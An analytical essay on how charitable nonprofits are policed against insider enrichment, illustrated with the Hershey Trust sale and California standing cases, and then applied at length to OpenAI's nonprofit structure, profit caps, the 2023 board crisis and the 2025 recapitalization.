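Suppose a director overcharges his charity by $100,000. If he is caught, he repays the money and owes the federal penalty tax of $25,000. He therefore profits, on average, as long as the chance of being caught is below 80 per cent. If he would also lose a position worth $500,000 to him, that threshold falls to 16 per cent.

Most of the deterrent in this example comes from losing the job, so informal enforcement can weaken deterrence even when the charity gets all its money back. If a letter leads the director to return the money quietly and he keeps his seat, he and others learn that the worst outcome is having to give the money back. But a letter may deter as well as a lawsuit would if it prompts the rest of the board to dismiss him. Officials publish almost nothing about which of these usually happens.

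If the IRS audited a random 1 per cent of charities each year, a director who overcharged every year for ten years would have about a 10 per cent chance of an audit in that time. But the IRS doesn't choose at random, and the states also receive complaints. According to Lott, whistle-blowers are one of the state offices' most frequent sources because the offices lack the resources to look for problems themselves. The director's risk therefore depends heavily on whether a bookkeeper or a fellow director will report him.

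These odds apply to everyday dealings. The chance of policing (p in the earlier formula) may be far higher for something as visible as a hospital sale. Weak routine enforcement matters more for d, the value of perquisites, than for p.

Some evidence suggests that stricter law changes behaviour. Desai and Yetman (2015), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, scored each state on its rules for governing nonprofits and compared the scores with what nonprofits did. Where the rules for detecting and punishing misconduct were stronger, nonprofits spent significantly more on charity, foundations paid out more, and managers earned less. In the working-paper version, stronger limits on distributing profits were associated with higher charitable spending and foundation payouts, while stricter reporting requirements were associated with lower pay for insiders.

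The result on reporting suggests that a rule can work even when prosecutions are rare. Once a charity has to disclose its chief executive's salary, donors and journalists can react to it, and donors give less after the press reports high pay. A state that assigns only half of one lawyer's time to charities could still restrain salaries through disclosure.

But the scores describe only the laws, and a state may not enforce a strict law. States with strict laws may also have larger charity offices, more active newspapers or a different mix of nonprofits, any of which could hold pay down. A more convincing study would follow nonprofits in one state before and after it tightened its rules, and compare them with nonprofits in a similar state that didn't.

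Even if the offices published their case numbers, readers could not tell whether a state with three cases a year had very honest charities or very poor detection. To find out, somebody would have to check a random sample of charities for insider dealings. The closest thing to this is a study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog within the IRS, of organisations that the IRS approved through its short application form between 2015 and 2019. It found that between 26 and 46 per cent did not qualify, as Atkins and colleagues report. Failing to qualify is not the same as enriching an insider, but even this widespread problem had not led to a comparable number of revocations.

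### Who else may sue?

If officials cannot watch every charity, one remedy is to let more people sue. California's statutes let a fairly wide range of parties sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation itself, a member, an officer, a director, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the attorney general. The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue. Ordinary donors, patients and students are not on the list, so they need the attorney general's permission.

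Directors are the most useful of the people allowed to sue, because they see the accounts and attend the meetings. The Supreme Court of California first let them sue in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, where a minority of a charity's trustees accused the majority of diverting its assets and the attorney general had declined to act. The court reasoned that the attorney general might never learn of such conduct and had many other responsibilities, and that trustees were too few to overwhelm the courts with lawsuits.

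A later case tested whether a board could end such a lawsuit by getting rid of the director who had brought it. Conrad Prebys, a philanthropist, died in 2016 and left what remained of his trust to his foundation. His son, whom he had cut out of the trust, threatened to contest it. The foundation's board authorised a settlement of up to $12 million plus estate taxes, and the trustee, who was also a director, settled for $15 million including taxes. Debra Turner, Prebys's partner for 16 years, was the only director to oppose a settlement. In May 2017 she sued the other four, alleging self-dealing and breach of their duties.

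That November the board held elections. The four defendants nominated and seconded one another, and nobody nominated Turner. She lost her seat, and also her membership, because only directors were members of the foundation. The trial court then dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director. The Court of Appeal agreed, comparing her to a shareholder who loses the right to sue on a company's behalf after selling the shares. According to the *Daily Journal*'s *California Supreme Court Review December 2022* (2022), the appeal judges accepted that the attorney general had limited resources to investigate nearly 114,000 registered charities, and that political concerns could discourage investigations.

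The state's highest court reversed the decision in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Chief Justice Guerrero, writing for the court, noted that the statutes let a director "bring an action" and do not require the director to stay on the board afterwards, whereas the rule for company shareholders covers lawsuits that they have "instituted or maintained". She also rejected the comparison with shareholders. A shareholder who sells has no further stake in the outcome, but people usually join a charity's board because they care about its cause or knew its founder, and they don't stop caring when they lose an election. Under the lower court's rule, directors accused of wrongdoing could end the case by voting out their accuser.

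The attorney general supported Turner's position. He told the court that he could not "work alone", because California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and that he could never know as much about a charity's money as its directors do. Courts in New York and Arizona had already reached the same result.

The decision protects a director who dissents, so it doesn't help when the whole board agrees. If all five directors of a nonprofit nursing home want to sell it cheaply to a friend, none of them will sue. A director who does sue wins nothing for herself, since any money recovered belongs to the charity. The process can also be slow. Turner spent more than six years establishing that she could continue her case, and the court did not decide whether the settlement was improper.

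Hansmann argued that donors and customers should also be allowed to sue. Judges feared that this would lead to harassing lawsuits, so he looked for such suits in two states with liberal rules on who could sue. A 1945 Wisconsin statute let any ten donors or beneficiaries enforce a charitable trust if the attorney general refused to act. He found no reported case of them doing so before the state apparently replaced the statute in 1969. New Jersey courts gave beneficiaries a similar right in the late 1960s, and he found no reported lawsuit against a charity there in the following decade. In any case, a judge could require plaintiffs to put up money for the defendants' costs, and could direct any recovery to the charity.

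If nobody in Wisconsin used the right to sue, though, it probably did little to deter dishonest directors. Hansmann recognised this and thought the harder problem was giving people a reason to sue. A donor who gave $500 to a hospital will not spend $200,000 on lawyers to recover the hospital's money. The people most likely to sue are those with a large gift at stake, those with a personal grievance, and groups who can share the cost. In the 1970s, for example, a federal court in Washington let patients sue the directors of a nonprofit hospital for mismanagement and self-dealing, and the patients eventually won.

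Donors have since gained some enforcement rights, and by 2008 almost half the states let the donor who set up a charitable trust enforce it alongside the attorney general. Most charities are corporations rather than trusts, so this helps fewer donors than it might seem. When making a gift, a donor can also reserve the right to sue, but someone giving through a website cannot negotiate the terms. Even very large donors can face a dispute over their right to sue, as Elon Musk did when he took OpenAI to court.

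### The sale of Hershey

More enforcement is not always better for the charity. The Milton Hershey School Trust funds a boarding school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust controlled more than three-quarters of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company, and its Hershey shares made up over half of its wealth. Under trust law, trustees should generally spread their investments, because a fund that depends on one company can lose a great deal if that company does badly. When the press reported in July 2002 that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake, the company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

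Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, went to court to stop the sale. He argued that it would lead to layoffs and plant closures that would hurt the surrounding community. He was running for governor at the time but denied that this influenced him. After he obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) used an event study to estimate the cost of blocking the sale. This method predicts how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes any difference from its actual movement to the news. The study found that news of the sale raised the company's value by over 25 per cent, and news of its cancellation reduced it by nearly 12 per cent. It estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the Trust lost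 roughly $850 million, or 15 per cent of its value. The Trust's loss comes to about $62,000 for every worker at the company, including those whose jobs the sale would not have threatened.

The loss to the Trust is the more reliable of these figures, because the Trust would have received the money even if the buyer had overpaid. The claim that society as a whole lost $2.7 billion is weaker, because share prices don't reflect the harm a sale would have done to the workers and the town, and part of the premium might have come from the layoffs Fisher feared. The estimate also rests on a single company, although Klick and Sitkoff ran several further tests to check that the price movements were not due to chance.

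It is less clear that the children lost much. The school had about 1,700 pupils, and by 2005 the Trust held $8.8 billion, more than $5 million per pupil. Another $850 million would have helped needy children only if the trustees had used it to educate more of them or educate them better. Klick and Sitkoff themselves doubt that such a large fund with such a narrow mission deserves its tax advantages. An attorney general concerned with the Trust's purpose might have asked why it served so few children, a question about its conduct that the sale did not raise.

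Brody records that Fisher's campaign later ran an advertisement crediting him with saving 6,000 jobs. He lost the election, and soon afterwards took part in a shake-up of the Trust's board. The outgoing governor signed a law requiring the Trust to get a court's approval before any future sale. The law also gave the attorney general and the community a say, although the charity existed to educate children.

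Klick and Sitkoff note that overseeing charities usually offers an elected attorney general little political reward. Hershey was an exception because the people who feared losing their jobs could vote. When a founder overcharges the nursing home he founded, the people harmed may never find out. An attorney general with only two lawyers to spare has a strong political reason to take up a case like Hershey, even though the rule on profits was written for cases like the nursing home.

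## What did OpenAI promise in 2015, and what survived until 2023?

OpenAI made its financial commitments in the certificate of incorporation that it filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, before it received any money. It declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its stated purposes, and barred its income and assets from ever benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If it dissolved, any assets left after it paid its debts would go to another charity or to a government.

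The promise about conduct was looser. OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It stated that the technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source" the technology "when applicable". Unlike the hospital's charter in *Queen of Angels*, the certificate gave a purpose that almost any AI laboratory could claim to serve. The certificate also did not mention safety.

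The directors could also rewrite that purpose themselves. The bylaws, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, made the directors OpenAI's only members, so they elected one another and voted on any amendment to the certificate or sale of substantially all the assets. OpenAI later dropped the commitment to open source from its purposes, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California to intervene. The petitioners argue that money given before the change must still serve the old purpose.

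OpenAI registered late in California, which gave charities 30 days to register after they first received assets. OpenAI received its first assets in January 2016, but the attorney general's office did not receive its registration form until August 2017.

OpenAI's other early statements went further than the certificate. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2016 it told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play any role in developing commercial products, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A lawyer who advises nonprofits told the news agency that an organisation may change such plans if it reports the change in its tax returns, as OpenAI did.

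In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." That duty is hard to enforce because humanity can't sue. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

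### Who relied on these promises?

The founding donors, including Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud computing business, together pledged $1 billion. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI received. Musk testified in 2026 that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Unlike an investor, he received no claim on future profits.

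OpenAI also used the promise to recruit. It wrote in its launch post that it believed "the goal and the structure are right" and hoped this mattered most to the best people in the field. Former employees later told a court that nonprofit control was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They were describing the arrangement after 2019, so some recruits trusted the nonprofit even after OpenAI took on investors.

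Suppliers gave OpenAI generous terms. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, many of them selected by Musk's side, and found that Amazon had let OpenAI use $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016, Altman negotiated a Microsoft donation of computing worth the same amount. In a slide deck, Microsoft cited OpenAI's freedom from the need for financial returns and predicted a "halo effect" for its own cloud business. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to value the nonprofit form.

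The public relied on the promise without choosing to. It gave up tax revenue because OpenAI was tax-exempt, and OpenAI told people that the benefits of a potentially dangerous technology would be widely shared.

In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talented researchers so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". This is the timing problem in the model, in which an organisation can change its form after donors have given and researchers have joined.

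### Could gifts have paid for the research?

OpenAI's defence is that its founders expected donations to be enough and were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI also had to compete for engineers with companies that were spending billions. It argued that firms with no charitable mission would overtake it unless it raised more capital.

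Microsoft's emails support much of this. In 2017 OpenAI asked for about 10,000 servers to train a system to play the computer game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. Microsoft had been willing to donate tens of millions, but in 2019 it would provide $1 billion only as an investor. In return it received a share of future profits, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing.

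Building the most advanced AI required investors, but OpenAI's purposes did not clearly require it to build the most advanced AI. Its certificate of incorporation mentioned only funding research, and the Charter said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. But the Charter also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. If that is right, OpenAI probably needed some outside capital, but it would still have mattered how much investors could take out and who had the power to refuse them.

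### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created a partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could receive profits up to a limit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and the nonprofit would receive any profits above the limit. Most of OpenAI's staff, then around 100 people, moved to the partnership.

The nonprofit also transferred assets to the partnership. In exchange it got a capped stake equal to the assets' independently appraised value, as well as its claim on profits above everyone's caps. The stake gave it some protection against a low valuation, as shares in Health Net had for the California Wellness Foundation.

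Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This gave the Charter some contractual force, at least between the partners and the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

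The first investors, including the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, told Fortune (2026) that it had invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its cap was therefore $5 billion. If its share of the profits came to $8 billion before the cap, the firm would keep $5 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion. If its share came to $4 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake.

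The investment bought roughly 5 per cent of the company, so OpenAI would have had to pay out about $100 billion in profits before this cap took effect. That is a very weak limit by ordinary standards. OpenAI replied that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected them to fall in later rounds. By 2021, Altman was saying the caps were in "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI did not disclose Microsoft's cap when it announced the deal in 2019. The terms in the table come from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath (2026) quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. The last column is the investment multiplied by the cap.

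| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times, rising by 20 per cent a year | $60 billion at first |

The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but there is good reason to believe them. The last column adds up to $92 billion, the return Microsoft targeted in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

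Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that OpenAI's cap on profits was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". When Musk was asked in court about his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is" (Fortune, 2026).

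The yearly increase weakened the cap further. A limit that grows by 20 per cent a year doubles in about four years if the increases compound. The longer investors wait, the more they are owed, and the nonprofit gets what is left only if OpenAI's profits outpace that growth.

The order of payment also favoured investors. Under the 2023 terms that Musk's lawyers describe, Microsoft would get 49 per cent of profits and the nonprofit 2 per cent until outside investors had received their full returns of $261 billion. If the other 98 per cent of profits all counted towards that total, the nonprofit would have received about $5 billion by the time investors were paid in full.

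After that point the position reversed. If OpenAI had eventually distributed $1 trillion, and Microsoft's cap had stayed at its starting level, the nonprofit would have received nearly $740 billion. The nonprofit therefore stood to get almost nothing if OpenAI became a very successful company, but most of the money if it achieved the kind of success it said it was preparing for. Its claim would be valuable only if the caps lasted until distributions grew that large, and the 2025 recapitalization removed them.

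### How insiders came to hold billions

OpenAI's nonprofit could not issue shares, but its partnership could give employees a stake in future profits. In 2019 OpenAI called this "startup-like equity" and said it needed to offer it to attract staff. It announced that employees' returns would also be capped, but gave no figure. A cap of 100 times the amount invested can't apply to employees who invested no money, so OpenAI must have set their caps another way.

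The size of some of these stakes became public in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which a jury decided in OpenAI's favour. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and its president, testified that he had invested no money in the company and that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That figure is almost 800 times what Musk says he donated.

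Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025 (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman has said he has no ownership stake in OpenAI (Quartz, 2026), though he has invested in companies that do business with it.

This happened without anyone having to break the rule on profits. The certificate protects the nonprofit's income and assets. The nonprofit gave nothing away when it exchanged its assets for a stake of equal value, and the partnership granted interests to its engineers as payment for their work. The later growth in value belonged to whoever held the interests, so it never became part of the nonprofit's earnings.

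Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the time of the trial, so Brockman's stake was about 3.5 per cent of the company. At the $1 billion valuation that Khosla accepted, that share would have been worth $35 million, which a board could probably have defended as pay for a co-founder of a promising company.

Brunson, a legal commentator quoted by Fortune (2026), said it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless it had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. The article also says the nonprofit kept all of the subsidiary's profits, but under the 2023 terms that was true only of profits above the caps.

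In the model, a stake of 3.5 per cent gives Brockman an insider share, k, of about 0.035 before counting any perquisites. That is less than a tenth of the nursing home manager's 0.4, but the sums are much larger. A decision that raises OpenAI's value by 1 per cent makes him about $300 million richer. If that decision means releasing a product before its safety tests are complete, his conscience and concern for his reputation have to outweigh that gain for him to wait. A large stake also gives him reason to avoid a scandal that would lower OpenAI's value, but not to avoid harm that falls entirely on other people.

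Musk's lawyers emphasized a line from Brockman's 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that the mission was his main motive and money a secondary one. Plenty of people have both motives, and his answer may well be honest. But the nonprofit form was supposed to limit how much insiders could profit, so that outsiders wouldn't have to judge their motives.

### November 2023

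The arrangement still depended on the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' approval. In 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

The directors had legal control but often lacked information. McCauley and Toner learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The directors also couldn't agree on new board members. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert, and that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

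On 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. McCauley later agreed under questioning that their reasons included his failure to tell them about ChatGPT's release and his misrepresentations about safety reviews. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Altman said there were misunderstandings and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

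The directors did not consult Microsoft, which heard of their decision only minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him and his colleagues. It estimated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and the equity they stood to lose would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

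Almost all of OpenAI's employees supported Altman, and many threatened to leave. On Tuesday OpenAI announced his return as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman asked its executives about possible directors before he agreed to the new board. Nadella wrote "No" about one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire describes this as close to a "shadow veto".

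The petitioners see these events as proof that the nonprofit had lost control. They say people with a financial interest in OpenAI overturned a decision the board had made to protect its charitable purpose. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told California's attorney general it was concerned that the nonprofit might be acting under the effective control of its own for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI calls the idea that staff acted for money "outrageous" and says they supported leaders who had spent years advancing the mission.

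We can't tell from the events which motive mattered more, because employees who believed in Altman and employees who feared for their equity both wanted him back. The sums were large enough to matter, since $25 billion among hundreds of employees comes to tens of millions of dollars each. Microsoft's readiness to match that equity would have made the threat to leave more credible, because staff who left could expect to lose little.

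Sutskever's actions are the hardest to explain by money alone. Messages between Altman, Nadella and an OpenAI executive imply that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested equity, which he put at risk when he voted to dismiss Altman. He changed his mind within days because, he testified, he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". That belief would give someone protecting $4 billion a reason to reverse course, but also someone who sincerely thought the mission needed OpenAI to survive.

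Others emphasize Microsoft's influence. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine argued at the time that its $13 billion investment had essentially given it implicit control of OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI denies that Microsoft ever controlled it and stresses that the nonprofit's board had an independent majority. The dismissal supports OpenAI on the legal point, since the directors removed the chief executive without asking their largest investor, and no court overruled them. But the company's value lay largely in employees who could leave, and Microsoft was prepared to hire them all.

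Letting the staff go might even have been consistent with the Charter, under which OpenAI was supposed to help a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. In 2019 it had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever confirmed in court that there were talks in 2023 about merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company, but they came to nothing. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger, because the 2019 partnership agreement required the approval of partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

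OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of the crisis stronger. Within months it had added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. These changes make the board more likely to hear about problems and less likely to deadlock. But if the board dismissed a popular chief executive, the staff could still threaten to leave, and they would have even more equity to protect.

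## What did the 2024-2025 restructuring change, and what did the attorneys general obtain?

In December 2024, a little over a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say than any other minority shareholder. Like the nursing home board that sells the home and makes grants with the proceeds, the nonprofit would have kept only the promise about money, even if it received a fair price.

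OpenAI never carried out that plan. The table compares it with the structure it would have replaced and with the recapitalization OpenAI completed in October 2025. Most entries follow the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, Page Hedley. The warrant in the last column is a right to receive more shares later.

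| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | 2025 recapitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board controls the business | The nonprofit is a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can stop releases on safety grounds |
| Directors' duty | The mission comes before profit | Balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit | Consider only the mission on safety and security; otherwise balance |
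| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Profit caps | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| State oversight | Covers the whole business, through the nonprofit | Covers only the nonprofit | Covers the nonprofit's powers over the PBC, plus 20 agreed conditions |

The range of 9 to 19 per cent comes from dividing the reported $30 billion by OpenAI's $340 billion valuation that investors were discussing in January 2025, and by its $157 billion valuation in October 2024.

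The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI could have kept an AGI system off the market if that served humanity better. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has only its general powers over directors and safety, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. The campaigners concede that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public.

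### How the first plan fell

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of a possible conversion came out. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so she can sue OpenAI on humanity's behalf.

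In April 2025 two groups of critics asked the attorneys general to act. The San Francisco Foundation's petition asked California to have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and given to charities independent of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected to the restructuring plan at any price. By then OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from building AGI. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit's control over how AGI is developed was so important to this purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duties. On that view a bigger stake for the nonprofit would not have helped, just as a higher rent would not have helped the hospital in *Queen of Angels*.

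In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the value of the stake it was reportedly going to receive. His bid seemed to show that the planned price was too low, as outside bids had shown for Health Net in 1991.

But Musk owned a competing company, xAI. The more the nonprofit received, the less would be left for the investors OpenAI needed, so a high bid could hurt OpenAI even if Musk expected its board to refuse. OpenAI called the bid a sham and cited a report that Musk's lawyers had offered to drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Musk might well have made that offer if he only wanted to obstruct OpenAI, but he might also have made it because he sincerely thought the assets should not be for sale.

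Musk was also bidding for control, which the December plan would have taken from the nonprofit, apparently without a separate payment. His offer was about 29 per cent of the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. The nonprofit eventually received a 26 per cent stake and kept the power to appoint directors. If the bid is a reasonable guide to the price, it suggests that the December plan would have paid the nonprofit far too little, but it is much weaker evidence against the deal that replaced it.

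OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. The AI newsletter Obsolete reported in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that OpenAI might have had to return $26.6 billion if it had failed to restructure.

OpenAI had agreed to these conditions itself, and they weakened the attorneys general's position. Most of the nonprofit's wealth was its claim on the business, so an attorney general who blocked the restructuring to protect that wealth could have cost the business $26.6 billion and made the nonprofit poorer.

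The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that OpenAI needed to restructure to raise money. Obsolete quotes his argument that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". That is true of the first investors but less convincing for later ones, whose caps were single-digit multiples and much more likely to be reached.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by her and by Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI's account also mentions its board's deliberations and conversations with civic leaders. Neither attorney general had sued, so a measure of enforcement that counts only lawsuits would miss the most important intervention in the case.

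The same announcement confirmed that OpenAI would remove the caps. Altman explained that they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This is an odd reason for the nonprofit to give them up, because if competition will keep OpenAI's profits below the caps, the caps cost investors nothing. Obsolete concluded that investors must have seen a real chance of reaching them. A more innocent explanation is that investors preferred ordinary shares, which they understood, to a complicated claim they had to value from scratch.

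### OpenAI's case for the new plan

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the San Francisco Foundation's petition in a letter to Bonta. They argued mainly that the critics were attacking a plan that no longer existed. They said the nonprofit would keep control, so OpenAI was not converting. The business had been in a for-profit company since 2019, and that company would now change its legal form.

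They also denied in the letter that anyone had diverted charitable assets. Those assets were mainly the nonprofit's capped stake and its claim on profits above everyone's caps. The nonprofit would now exchange both for shares in the PBC, which it could use sooner to pay for charitable work. They defended the private gains of staff and investors by arguing that a charity may pursue its mission through a company that also benefits other people, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

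The petitioners compared OpenAI's restructuring with the health conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI replied that those cases rested on statutes that did not apply to it, and this argument has some force. California's law on selling nonprofit hospitals, for example, covers health facilities, not AI laboratories. The attorneys general therefore had to rely on their general powers over charities.

But Blue Cross of California had also called its plan a restructuring, and the label did not settle how much the charity was owed. The Mozilla example shows that a charity may control a company, but it does not show what a charity should accept for giving up part of its claim on one.

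OpenAI also repeated its argument from 2019 that it needed more capital to keep up with its rivals. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. In 2019, however, OpenAI had responded to the same problem by creating the caps it now wanted to remove.

The May plan still did not guarantee that the mission would come first, as it had under the old company's operating agreement. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a second letter to the attorneys general that the PBC's directors would have to put the mission first only if its certificate of incorporation required it. Without that requirement, the nonprofit could control the company's board, but the directors it appointed would be legally free to trade the mission off against profit.

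### The California memorandum

The attorneys general kept negotiating until October. In September they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They called the deaths "unacceptable", said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, and promised to enforce that duty. They would have struggled to make this argument under the December plan, because a separate company would have been selling ChatGPT.

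OpenAI and California signed the six-page memorandum on 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). OpenAI accepted several conditions, and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

The nonprofit holds a special class of PBC shares, Class N. While it keeps them, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or amend its rules in ways that particularly hurt the Class N shareholder.

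These powers would be a stronger check on the PBC if the two boards had fewer members in common. When the recapitalization closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that if the nonprofit's board dismissed the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, nearly all of its members would be removing themselves from the PBC's board.

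The exception is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and gives the chair the right to attend the PBC's board meetings and see its papers. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The other directors still have two sets of duties. They must take yearly training on how to keep the two separate, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

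A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete cites research by watchdog groups on possible conflicts of interest for three directors whom OpenAI counts as independent. All three run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth.

The most valuable condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. It covers all of the Safety and Security Committee's decisions and the PBC board's own decisions on these issues. This partly fills the gap that the campaigners had found in May. On all other issues, the directors still balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

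The rule's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not fully define. Suppose the PBC has to choose whether to spend $1 billion on safety research or a new data centre. Directors must consider only the mission if they treat this as a safety decision, but they may also consider which option would make shareholders richer if they treat it as an ordinary budget decision. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company's interests and the public's often conflict.

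A director who considers only the mission could still vote for an early release, sincerely believing that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Another might vote the same way because of the share price but cite the same safety argument. An outsider would have trouble telling them apart, so the campaigners want the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing when it makes a decision.

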